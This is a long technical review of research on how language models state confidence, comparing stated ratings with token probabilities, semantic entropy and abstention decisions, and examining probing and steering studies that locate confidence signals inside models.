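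Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent models from being confidently wrong. They defend leaving correctness to the original training and using their own step only to make the model's uncertainty visible. This is reasonable for studying models, but many users will take "It is certain" to mean that the answer is true.

Consistency can also be too low when a question has several right answers. A film may have two producers, and a person can be both a novelist and a journalist. Yona and colleagues warn that their rules for removing such questions from PopQA may be imperfect. About 8% of the PopQA questions in Eikema and colleagues' later evaluation ask for someone's occupation.

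Vague answers cause the opposite error. The repeated answers will not contradict "The capital is a city in Tanzania", so its confidence is 1. Yona and colleagues tested a prompt instructing models to answer less specifically when unsure. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it earns little credit under cMFG. Answers that become fully consistent move into the top bin, which counts for only a tenth of the score, and the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

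The way researchers collect the repeated answers also affects the comparison. *MetaFaith* describes using beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable continuations it finds. These normally differ in wording, whereas independent samples can repeat. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, beam search may return several different letters even if the model would choose the same one almost every time. The share of contradictions then no longer estimates how often the model would change its answer.

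When questions have an answer key, researchers can measure the main weakness by counting the wrong answers that none of the 20 repeats contradicts.

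## Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities and later decisions

Repeated sampling shows how often a model's answer changes. Two other signs of its confidence are the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens and whether it keeps its answer when it has the option to withhold it. Studies from 2026 compared stated confidence with both and found that it is more closely related to the later decision than to the token probability.

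### Token probability for a multiple-choice answer

Before a model writes an option letter, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. Researchers keep only the logits of the option letters and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$, and $T$ is a temperature, normally 1. The confidence is the probability of the option that the model chose. Suppose a model wrongly picks Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital:

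| Option | Logit | Probability | Probability with $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | 10 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Dodoma | 6 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Arusha | 2 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mwanza | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

The raw confidence is 0.98. Instruction-tuned models often produce probabilities this extreme, so many researchers apply temperature scaling. They find the value of $T$ that gives the lowest calibration error on a separate set of questions, then use it on the test questions. Here, a temperature of 4 lowers the confidence to 0.63, but Dar es Salaam remains the top option.

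### Semantic entropy for a free answer

A free answer has no option letter, and the same answer can take many forms. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.
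3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $c$. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. After merging the two versions of "Paris", the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

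The grouping is fairly reliable on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, and the smaller model's classifications were correct for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

However, their formula for estimating the entropy from samples looks wrong. It averages $-\ln p(c)$ over the meanings found, weighting each equally. This gives 1.20 instead of 0.33 for the 0.9 and 0.1 split, and 0.69 for an even split between two cities, so the nearly settled question would look more uncertain than the evenly divided one. Averaging over the sampled answers would avoid the problem by giving common meanings more weight, and the researchers' code may well do that. A recent variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), groups the sampled answers by the distances between their numerical representations. It rescales the answers' probabilities to sum to one before computing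 the entropy over the groups.

### Thirty models and three tests

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with both proxies in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options and covered topics such as grammar, paraphrases, cause and effect, and general knowledge. The other two, TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, required free-form answers. Each model gave an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

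On the tasks with fixed options, the researchers separately tested association (whether stated confidence and token probability rise and fall together), the closeness of the two values, and calibration. The results for association depend heavily on what goes into the correlation:

| What each data point represents | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for one task, model and prompt | All | 0.48 |
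| Averages for one task, model and prompt | Base | 0.26 |
| Averages for one task, model and prompt | Instruction-tuned | about 0 |
| One question (mean of the correlations within each setting) | All | 0.135 |

The pooled correlation of 0.48 is higher than the correlation for either type of model alone because tuned models score higher on both measures. Suppose four base models have average token probabilities of 0.55 or 0.65 and average stated confidence of 0.7 or 0.8, with one model for each combination. Four tuned models average 0.85 or 0.95 on each measure, again with one model for each combination. The two measures are uncorrelated within each group, but pooling the eight models gives a correlation of 0.79, which comes entirely from the difference between the groups.

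Averages also don't show how closely the two signals match on individual questions, which matters to someone deciding which answers to check. A correlation of 0.135 across questions means that one signal accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the other.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the zero in the table that tuned models' numbers are unrelated to their token probabilities. Across individual questions, the tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than the base models:

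| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated confidence and token probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Calibration error of token probability | 0.13–0.14 | 0.286 |

The difference in correlation is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the tuned models' larger distance and larger calibration error for stated confidence are both significant. The last row, from a separate comparison in the same study, suggests that the tuned models' raw token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as their stated confidence.

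Zhang and colleagues also report that association tends to be higher on easier tasks, but the trend across the eight tasks is not statistically significant unless one task, Ruin Names, is excluded. In that task, models choose the funniest misspelling of a band or film title. Accuracy was fairly low, yet association was high, perhaps because both signals responded to how familiar an option looked.

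### Scores bunched near the top

A model can't express small differences in confidence if it almost always says 9 or 10. Suppose its token probabilities on five questions are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. If it states 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1. If it states 9 for the first four questions and 10 for the last, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though stated confidence never falls as the probability rises. If the 10 is on the middle question instead, the correlation is zero. When scores are bunched like this, one or two answers can determine the correlation.

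Bunching in the token probabilities has the same effect. Larger tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1, and the association stayed flat or fell as tuned models got larger. In base models, the association tended to rise with size because larger models gave more varied numbers.

A statistical model of all the settings supports this explanation. Settings with more widely spread stated confidence had higher correlations but also larger distances between stated confidence and token probability. A language model that varies its stated confidence more can rank its answers better even though the numbers are further off. The researchers don't claim that forcing a model to vary its numbers would improve them.

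### Praise, insults and example scores

Zhang and colleagues also added short remarks before the questions for three of the models. The remarks were critical (such as "Your last answer was full of mistakes"), complimentary (such as calling the model a genius) or irrelevant (such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster).

| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
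|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect the token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, insults and the remark about the toaster all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability. The researchers attribute this to the user's attitude, but the toaster remark had about as much effect as the insults. Most of the change may come from putting any extra text before the question, with praise adding a little more. Telling the model to report its own token probabilities made no significant difference.

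The prompt for base models included two solved questions, each with a confidence score, and these example scores also affected the results. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores bunched together and the association fell. High example scores pushed the answers towards 8, 9 and 10. Pairs of neighbouring scores, such as 5 and 6, worked best. The researchers used them in the main study partly because they gave higher correlations on three of the eight tasks, so the 0.135 may slightly overstate the association.

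### Free answers

For free-form answers, the researchers sampled five responses to each question and compared the average stated confidence with semantic entropy. Across ten pairs of base and tuned models, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy on TriviaQA averages about 0.19 for the base models and 0.40 for the tuned ones. On CoQA, the averages are about −0.03 and 0.08.

The prompts probably lowered these correlations. Each example answer came with a random confidence score between 0 and 10, so the scores in the examples were unrelated to the answers. Base models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, which could explain why they did worse.

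In a further test of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, stated confidence on the multiple-choice tasks was positively correlated with token probability in 15 of 16 settings, but often negatively correlated with low entropy. For the entropy comparison, the researchers had the model rate every option and averaged the ratings, so greater certainty can lower the average. A model that rates one option 10 and three options 0 averages 2.5, while an undecided model that rates all four at 5 averages 5. The negative correlations make entropy and token probability appear to disagree as proxies, but they are weak evidence against either one.

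### Stated confidence as a lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from the model's internal confidence to the text. Many different internal states can produce the same stated score, such as a 9, so the score loses detail, and it may also be too high overall. The scores can still be useful. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and took a majority vote, accuracy was 73.1%. Weighting the votes by the stated scores raised it to 78.3%.

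This reading assumes that the stated number starts out as the same confidence that the token probabilities measure. The correlation could also be weak because the number comes partly from a different source. In that case, stated confidence should contain information that the token probabilities lack, and one way to check for it is to examine a later decision by the model.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

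Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option trivia questions and, in a separate request, rated each answer on a scale of ten labelled classes. The researchers then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one.

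GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its temperature-scaled token probabilities from the first round helped predict which ones. For every 10-point increase in this confidence, the chance of abstaining fell by about 12 points. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia.

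However, GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective. It abstained on more than half the questions, but its accuracy on those it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The researchers then told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. The experiment shows that these models can follow a confidence threshold, but not that they do so reliably regardless of the wording.

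In all four models analyzed, stated confidence and token probability were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each helped predict whether the model would abstain even when the other was known. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at predicting whether an answer was right.

### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined that result more closely. A model first answered a question. In a second request, it saw its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. In a third, it saw the answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain. The third request didn't include the rating, and the second didn't mention abstention.

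The main experiment used four models without extended reasoning and two sets of multiple-choice questions, which makes eight combinations. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and the stated classes with 0.53 to 0.65. The order was different for predicting the later decision. These are the AUROCs on the trivia questions:

| Model | Stated class: right or wrong | Stated class: commit or abstain | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: commit or abstain |
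|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Kumaran subtracts the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for the decision. Across the eight combinations, the median gap was +0.13 for the stated classes and +0.018 for token probability. For confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100, it was +0.20, excluding one combination in which the model output 100 more than 98% of the time. Token probability was still a good predictor of the decision, and in GPT-4o a better one than the stated class, but it mostly predicted decisions about as well as it predicted correctness.

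The gaps persisted when Kumaran removed a warning from the abstention prompt that told the models to be careful and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They also appeared in four reasoning models on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, with a median of +0.16 for the stated classes. Token probability is a less informative comparison for reasoning models, because they have usually settled on an answer by the time they write it, and the probability is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Kumaran therefore had to read the probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it. In four of the seven combinations where these probabilities were available, stated confidence predicted correctness better.

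### Separating two explanations for the gap

A positive gap doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides evidence about correctness. Suppose a model states 90% for ten answers, of which seven are right, and 60% for another ten, of which five are right. It commits to the answers at 90% and abstains from the rest. Stated confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60. The gap is 0.40 because the model used its stated confidence to decide.

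Kumaran contrasts this explanation with another, that stated confidence also includes a separate readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To test the two explanations, he removed the part of each stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder, called the residual, shows whether the model rated an answer higher or lower than the answer's token probability would suggest.

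The residual predicted the later decision in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). The reverse analysis removed from token probability whatever stated confidence could predict. That residual still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a component tied to commitment, while token probability mainly reflects the evidence for the answer.

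The test separates the explanations less well than he suggests, because the residual could predict the decision even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. He argues that it couldn't, since the residual would then be pure noise. But in his own description of that case, the model decides by comparing the noisy estimate with a threshold, so the noise affects the decision too. Suppose two answers have the same token probability of 0.7, but by chance the model's estimate is 90% for one and 50% for the other. If the model commits to any answer above 70%, it commits to the first and not the second, so the residuals predict both decisions even though they are pure noise.

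The analysis rules out noise that arises only as the model writes the number. The model couldn't see its rating when it decided, so the rating and the decision must have a common source. Because the residual doesn't predict correctness, that source doesn't seem to be extra evidence about the answer. It could be a readiness to commit, or a mistake in the model's assessment of its answer. For instance, a wrong option might look familiar, which would raise the rating and make the model more likely to commit.

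In several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, which Kumaran treats as especially strong evidence. But subtracting a good measure of correctness from a poor one can produce that result by itself. If both measures are higher for familiar topics, but only token probability is higher for right answers, subtracting token probability leaves a residual that is lower for right answers.

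Both later requests also show the model its previous answer and ask for a judgment, while the original question asks for an answer. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between producing an answer and reviewing one. A fairer comparison would use the probability the model assigns to "true" when reviewing its own answer, because this is a token probability from the same kind of request.

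### Decisions under penalties, delegation and nudges

Other experiments suggest that models use their confidence only partly when they decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

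$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The break-even confidence for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and 99% when it is 100. The models mostly kept answering even when the penalties were high, and did much worse than a simple rule that abstained based on their stated confidence. This confidence contained useful information about correctness that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

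The two experiments test different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Kumaran's. Kumaran kept the instructions fixed and tested whether a model committed to the answers it rated highly. The penalty experiment tested whether the model became more cautious when the penalty for mistakes was larger. A model that always used the same confidence threshold could pass the first test and fail the second. GPT-4o did adjust when the instructions named a percentage, so the difficulty may be in working out the right threshold from a penalty.

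Researchers can also study a model's decisions without asking it for a confidence rating. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question itself or hands it over. In most of the models tested, the model's earlier token probabilities or correctness helped predict its choice, even after the researchers controlled for superficial features of the questions.

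However, such decisions are easy to influence. *Nudgeability* (2026) exposed reasoning models to language expressing confidence or doubt. Across 18 experiments with open models, switching between the two changed how often models delegated by a median of 20.6 percentage points, and for some models by more than 50. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem alone.

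### Whether readiness to commit is a form of uncertainty

If Kumaran is right that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit, it isn't obvious whether that readiness counts as internal uncertainty.

A good argument that the rating counts as confidence comes from animal research, where a rat's willingness to wait for a reward is treated as confidence because it shows how much the rat will risk on its choice. A language model's rating predicts a comparable choice in a separate request, across different models and prompts. The rating is often a poor guide to correctness, but people can also be sincerely confident and wrong. Kumaran calls the rating a "behaviour-facing" confidence signal and notes that a subjective estimate needn't be well calibrated to count as confidence. On this view, a model that gives a rating of 95% and then keeps a wrong answer has reported its confidence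 faithfully.

The opposing argument is that someone can decline to answer for reasons other than doubt. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis may still keep quiet because a mistake would be dangerous. Models' decisions also depend on such factors. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the trivia questions with the warning in the prompt and on 35% without it, although the questions and its answers were the same. The user also asked the model to rate how likely its answer was to be correct, and the rating doesn't measure that if it mainly reflects a trained habit of caution or boldness.

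In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that language models have credences, mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in a claim, though the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have credences, the experimental techniques that researchers use may not track them, in which case most statements about how confident a model is would be false. Liu and colleagues report a more skeptical view, that models only appear to assess themselves because they reproduce patterns of behavior from their training data. A model that imitates people's hesitation about obscure subjects would give low ratings and abstain on the same questions, without assessing anything. Controlling for difficulty, as measured by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, barely changed Kumaran's results for non-reasoning models, but this may not rule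 out imitation, because a question can sound obscure without being hard for a model.

The warning in GPT-4o's prompt is weaker evidence for the opposing side than it first appears. It changed how often the model abstained, but it may have done so only by raising the confidence the model needed to answer, without changing how confident it was. The doctor's 90% doesn't change either when the stakes rise. A direct test would tell the model how serious a mistake would be before it rates an answer. If the rating stayed the same while the decision changed, the rating would behave like an estimate of correctness, however inaccurate. If the rating fell as mistakes became more serious, it would be measuring willingness to commit to an answer. Kumaran's ratings can't settle this, because the models gave all of them before any mention of a user or the option to abstain.

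## Tracing stated confidence inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's behavior alone where its stated confidence comes from, but with open models they can inspect and change the computation. They have found a signal for stated confidence just after the answer, and changing this signal raises or lowers that confidence. It is less clear how the signal relates to accuracy, or to the hedges a model writes without being asked.

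### Probing, steering and patching

Each layer of a language model computes separate activations at every token. A mechanism called attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at one token can't depend on anything that comes after it.

Probing tests whether a quantity is readable from the activations:

1. Run the model on many questions and record the activations $h$ at one position and layer.
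2. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ predicts the quantity, such as the confidence the model goes on to state.
3. Test the prediction on new questions.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers usually subtract the average activations for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. If the stated confidence changes, the model's output depends on the direction of that difference.

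Patching copies activations from one run to another. Researchers first run the model on a normal prompt, then damage part of the prompt, such as the answer, so that the stated confidence changes. They then repeat the damaged run but restore the original activations at one position and layer. If the original confidence returns, those activations contained enough information to produce it.

Probing alone can't show that a model uses what the probe reads. Suppose the activations at some position are just two numbers, and the stated confidence depends only on the first. If the second usually rises and falls with the first, a probe can predict the stated confidence from the second alone, even though changing the second would have no effect on the stated confidence.

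Successful probes are easy to overinterpret. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong intermediate result in the earlier text. Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but were near chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally without acting on it. However, every problem in the second test contained an error, so a perfect error detector would give them all the same high score, for an AUROC of 0.5, whether or not the model used the information. A better test would be to change the error signal and see whether the final answer changes.

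### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or forms an assessment while processing the answer and retrieves it later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which got 77.4% of their trivia questions right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

The prompt contained a question and Gemma's earlier answer, then a newline, then a request for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote the class. The newline comes before the request, so its activations can't depend on the request.

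To steer the model's stated confidence, the researchers derived a direction by contrasting 25 answers rated "Almost certain" with 25 rated "No chance". Adding this direction at the newline changed the stated confidence most in layers 21–25 of the model's 62, while adding it at the final colon worked best in layers 30–35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline or at the colon before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first word.

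In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered the confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's activations at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring those of the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon's activations in late layers recovered almost all of it, which is unsurprising because the model converts those activations directly into its output.

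Kumaran and colleagues swapped the newline's activations between questions to test whether they store only what the answer was. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift. The newline's activations therefore contain information linked to confidence that carries over to an unrelated question.

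Blocking attention between particular tokens shows how the information travels. With the full prompt, the approximate results were:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon can't read the question or answer | 10% |
| Final colon can't read the token after the newline (control) | 10% |
| No later token can read the newline | 20% |
| No later token can read the answer | 70% |
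| Only the newline can read the answer | 40% |

Blocking only the final colon's access to the newline had no more effect than the control, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them could relay the information. With a much shorter prompt, blocking this connection changed about 21% of ratings, compared with 10% for the control. Information moved from the answer to the newline mainly in layers 22–28 and from the newline to the colon mainly in layers 30–36, which is consistent with the rating drawing on the answer through the newline.

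These results show that the final colon doesn't need to attend directly to the question or answer. The paper concludes that they also rule out computing confidence on request, but when only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so other later tokens must also contribute. Some of those tokens belong to the request, so part of the assessment may take place after the model has processed it. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval from the newline the dominant route, though not the only one. Patching the newline recovered only a quarter of the confidence, so "a major route" would be safer.

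It's also uncertain whether the signal forms while a model writes an answer. Gemma was reading an answer back, and the prompt began by telling it that it would see an answer it had provided. The original answers came from a prompt that already contained instructions about confidence. The paper argues that reading and writing the same answer produce identical activations, but this is only true if the preceding text is also identical. Repeating the experiment with answers written in ordinary conversation would settle this.

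The main pattern held up with a numeric scale, on mathematics and MMLU questions, and in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It also appeared in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, except that erasing the information at the newline didn't disrupt that model's ratings, apparently because its written reasoning contained the same information, especially near the end.

### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal was just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of these probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's activations explained a further 38%. The 38% is probably an underestimate, because the newline's activations explained about 75% of the variance in another of the paper's analyses, which used different regression settings.

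Stated confidence therefore doesn't simply reflect token probability. The comparison is uneven, though, because a probe can use thousands of activations, while the baseline had only six numbers. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so answer consistency or semantic entropy would be a fairer baseline and might explain some of the additional 38%.

The extra information also doesn't make stated confidence better than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability. This fits the commit-or-abstain results, in which stated confidence contained information about the model's later decision that had little to do with correctness.

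Probes could also read stated confidence and correctness at the token after the newline, but steering and patching there had no effect, so the model doesn't seem to use the information at that token for its rating.

The swap experiment doesn't show whether the newline stores a finished confidence judgment or information the model later uses to make one, such as how familiar the answer looks. Familiar answers usually get high ratings, so swapping in a familiar answer's activations would raise the rating in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two by using familiar answers that the model rates low, such as popular misconceptions it has learned to reject.

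### Accuracy and confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why stated confidence so often differs from accuracy. They worked mainly with base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One kind of prompt asked the model to solve a problem, another asked only for its chance of solving it, and a third asked for both. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

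With the first prompt, a probe predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts, explaining up to 55% of the variance on test questions. With the second, another probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B (identical directions have a cosine of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Miao and Ungar conclude that a model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

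Perpendicular weights don't by themselves show that the two readings are unrelated. In the earlier example with two activations, one probe could read only the first number, with weights (1, 0), and another only the second, with weights (0, 1). These weights are exactly perpendicular. But if the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, so do the readings. In general, for weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation is

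$$r=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top\Sigma w_1)(w_2^\top\Sigma w_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This always equals the cosine only if the activations are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, which is rarely true in a language model.

Two random directions would also probably have a cosine near zero. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations at each position, and in a space that large, the cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. Even two probes for the same quantity could have a low cosine, because many sets of weights can predict it about equally well. Training two accuracy probes on separate halves of the questions would show how low the cosine gets when both probes measure the same thing.

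Miao and Ungar recognized this problem and measured the relation between the readings in an appendix. They extracted ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, then looked for the combinations of the leading five in each set that correlated most strongly on test questions. The highest correlation was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing all ten accuracy directions left 96–99% of the ability to predict stated confidence, and removing all ten confidence directions left 72–96% of the ability to predict accuracy.

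This is much better evidence than the cosine, and it suggests that the relation is weak but not absent. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because noise in a measure of accuracy lowers its correlation with anything else, and the accuracy directions in the appendix explained at most about a third of the variance, compared with 55% for the main probe.

The accuracy probe also doesn't show that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers trained the probe on graded answers, which the model doesn't have when it rates its confidence. The probe may just recognize the type of problem, and the model may never have learned how accurate it is on that type.

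### Rating and solving in the same prompt

Miao and Ungar also computed two directions from differences in average activations. One ran from low-confidence ratings to high-confidence ones, and the other from problems the model usually failed to those it usually solved. The cosine between these directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine was negative in every layer and fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that working on the problem interferes with the rating.

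But under the combined prompt the model has to give the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any solution. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal. It might have happened because the model prepares differently when it has to solve a problem, or because the prompt ends with different wording.

Group averages also reflect any other differences between the groups. If the combined prompt leads a model to give higher confidence ratings on long, difficult problems, the high-confidence group will contain more of the problems it fails. The two directions will then point opposite ways even if nothing has interfered with the model's judgment. Repeating the comparison among problems of similar length and difficulty would test this explanation.

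### Model, prompt and timing

The two studies seem to disagree about whether stated confidence reflects an assessment of the answer. Their designs differ in several ways:

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Base models with 7–8 billion parameters |
| Main questions | Trivia | Mathematics |
| What the model rates | An answer in the prompt | Its chance of solving a problem |
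| Position of the activations | Just after the answer | End of the prompt, before any answer |
| Compared with | The answer's token probabilities | Accuracy over 50 attempts |

Subject matter and model size probably don't explain the contrast, because Kumaran and colleagues also found the newline signal on mathematics problems and in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Miao and Ungar also studied. Instruction tuning may matter, because a base model has had little training in rating its own confidence.

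Timing seems the most likely explanation, because a signal that forms mostly after the answer would be missing from activations recorded before it. Before answering, a model can base its confidence only on the question. In Gemma, probes explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence just before the answer, compared with about 75% just after it.

The findings are also compatible, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kumaran and colleagues showed that stated confidence reflects more than token probability, but didn't measure the angle between confidence and accuracy. A study could show how much of the contrast is due to timing by running both prompts on the same model and questions, and applying the same probes before and after the answer.

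### Steering the number

Miao and Ungar could move stated confidence over a wide range. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, and it fell to 18% or rose to 86% depending on which way they steered. Steering directions from base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions, for example lowering the tuned Llama's average confidence from 88% to 11%.

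To find the confidence direction, they attached notes to the rating request. In one note, they told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to rate most problems below 20, while in others they encouraged confidence. They then compared high and low ratings of the same problem. This controls for the problem's difficulty but makes the notes the main difference between the two groups. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure rather than the model's own assessment.

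They also used steering to improve calibration. A probe estimated the chance that the model would solve a problem, and steering moved the stated confidence towards that estimate. The calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. However, the steered confidence is essentially the probe's estimate, which they could have reported directly. The improvement shows that the probe works, but not that the model has become better at reporting its own uncertainty.

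### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high. They asked two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to answer questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. They measured how strongly the models favored high numbers over low ones just before writing the rating, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed.

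About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of this preference. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of it. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

The researchers also replaced the model's answer with other answers and recorded the change in its preference for high numbers. In one example, Qwen had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden was an architect. The table shows this example with the average changes over many questions:

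| Replacement answer | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Right answer, worded differently | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | "board game" | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by about the same amount. The components therefore seem to respond to whether the model chose the answer, regardless of whether it's true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar bias in behavior. Models gave higher ratings to answers presented as their own.

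However, Zhao and colleagues searched for these components using only wrong answers for which substituting the right answer sharply lowered confidence. For some other wrong answers, the substitution *raised* confidence, and the same search on those cases found a top ten that shared no components with the first. These models may therefore recognize some right answers through a different part of the network.

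### Calibration without discrimination

Zhao and colleagues then changed the ten most important components and measured calibration on the full question sets. They either replaced the components' activations with an average or subtracted a direction associated with overconfidence. These are some of the results:

| Questions and model | Intervention | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
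| PopQA, Qwen | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| PopQA, Llama | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| PopQA, Llama | Replaced with average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| PopQA, Llama | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| PopQA, Llama | Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| MMLU, Qwen | None | 0.281 | 0.310 |
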